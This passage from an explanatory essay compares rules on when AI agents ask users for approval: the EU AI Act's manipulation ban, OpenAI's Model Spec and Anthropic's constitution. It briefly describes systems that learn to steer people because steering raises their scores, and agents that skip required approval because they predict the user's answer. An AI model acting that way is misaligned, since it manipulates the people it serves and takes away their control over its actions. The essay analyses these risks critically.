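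The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and remains in force in late 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

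The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that wasn't the objective. This matters for systems that learn to steer people because steering raises their scores. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether the ban covers a technique that nobody intended. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes most of the steering in the earlier examples. If the assistant's leading question about travel costs gets Nadia home late a few times, that probably isn't significant harm, but talking her into an unsafe medicine could be.

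### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written instructions about when to ask. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* combines several of the four rules. An agent and its user first agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. Under a consent rule, the agent may not go beyond this scope without new approval, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If the user's goals or values are unclear, the agent should lean towards caution and avoid mistakes it can't undo.

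OpenAI also wants agents to settle the most important uncertainties early and avoid unnecessary questions. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a limit of $4,000, and asks for one confirmation instead of asking about each booking. Part of the aim is to avoid approval fatigue.

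The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals more with memory and privacy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises the new rules. A model shouldn't use a fact about someone "merely because it is available" or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what the person told it from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be expensive, it should ask or state its assumption. For example, an agent that normally pays bills automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed.

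Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes another of OpenAI's examples. A user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and in a later conversation she asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT must leave the pregnancy out of the message. The same rule would protect Nadia's answer after she had given it, but it doesn't determine whether the health assistant should have asked.

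OpenAI also wants models to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's instruction that models not treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. By that standard, the assistant may not skip a required approval even if it is sure that Nadia would say yes. Mowshowitz regrets that another change lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before.

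Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so the constitution also tells Claude to look for ways to ask while it continues with other work, or to make choices that people can easily reverse. Anthropic adds that stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a destructive action. This is close to a price rule, but without any numbers.

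Neither company gives its models a query cost or a maximum number of questions. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Changed bank details are an easy case, because fraud is a serious risk and nobody minds being asked. The painkiller case is harder. Under OpenAI's rules, the sensitive subject and the risk of a serious mistake are both reasons to ask, but Nadia might not want the question precisely because the subject is sensitive.

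A model may not follow its written instructions. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, even though the developers' own models judged the results. Those models date from 2025, but OpenAI said of the October 2026 version of its rules that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's rules require a model to explain honestly why it personalised an answer, so KIberblick suggests that users ask, but someone else still has to check whether the explanation is true.
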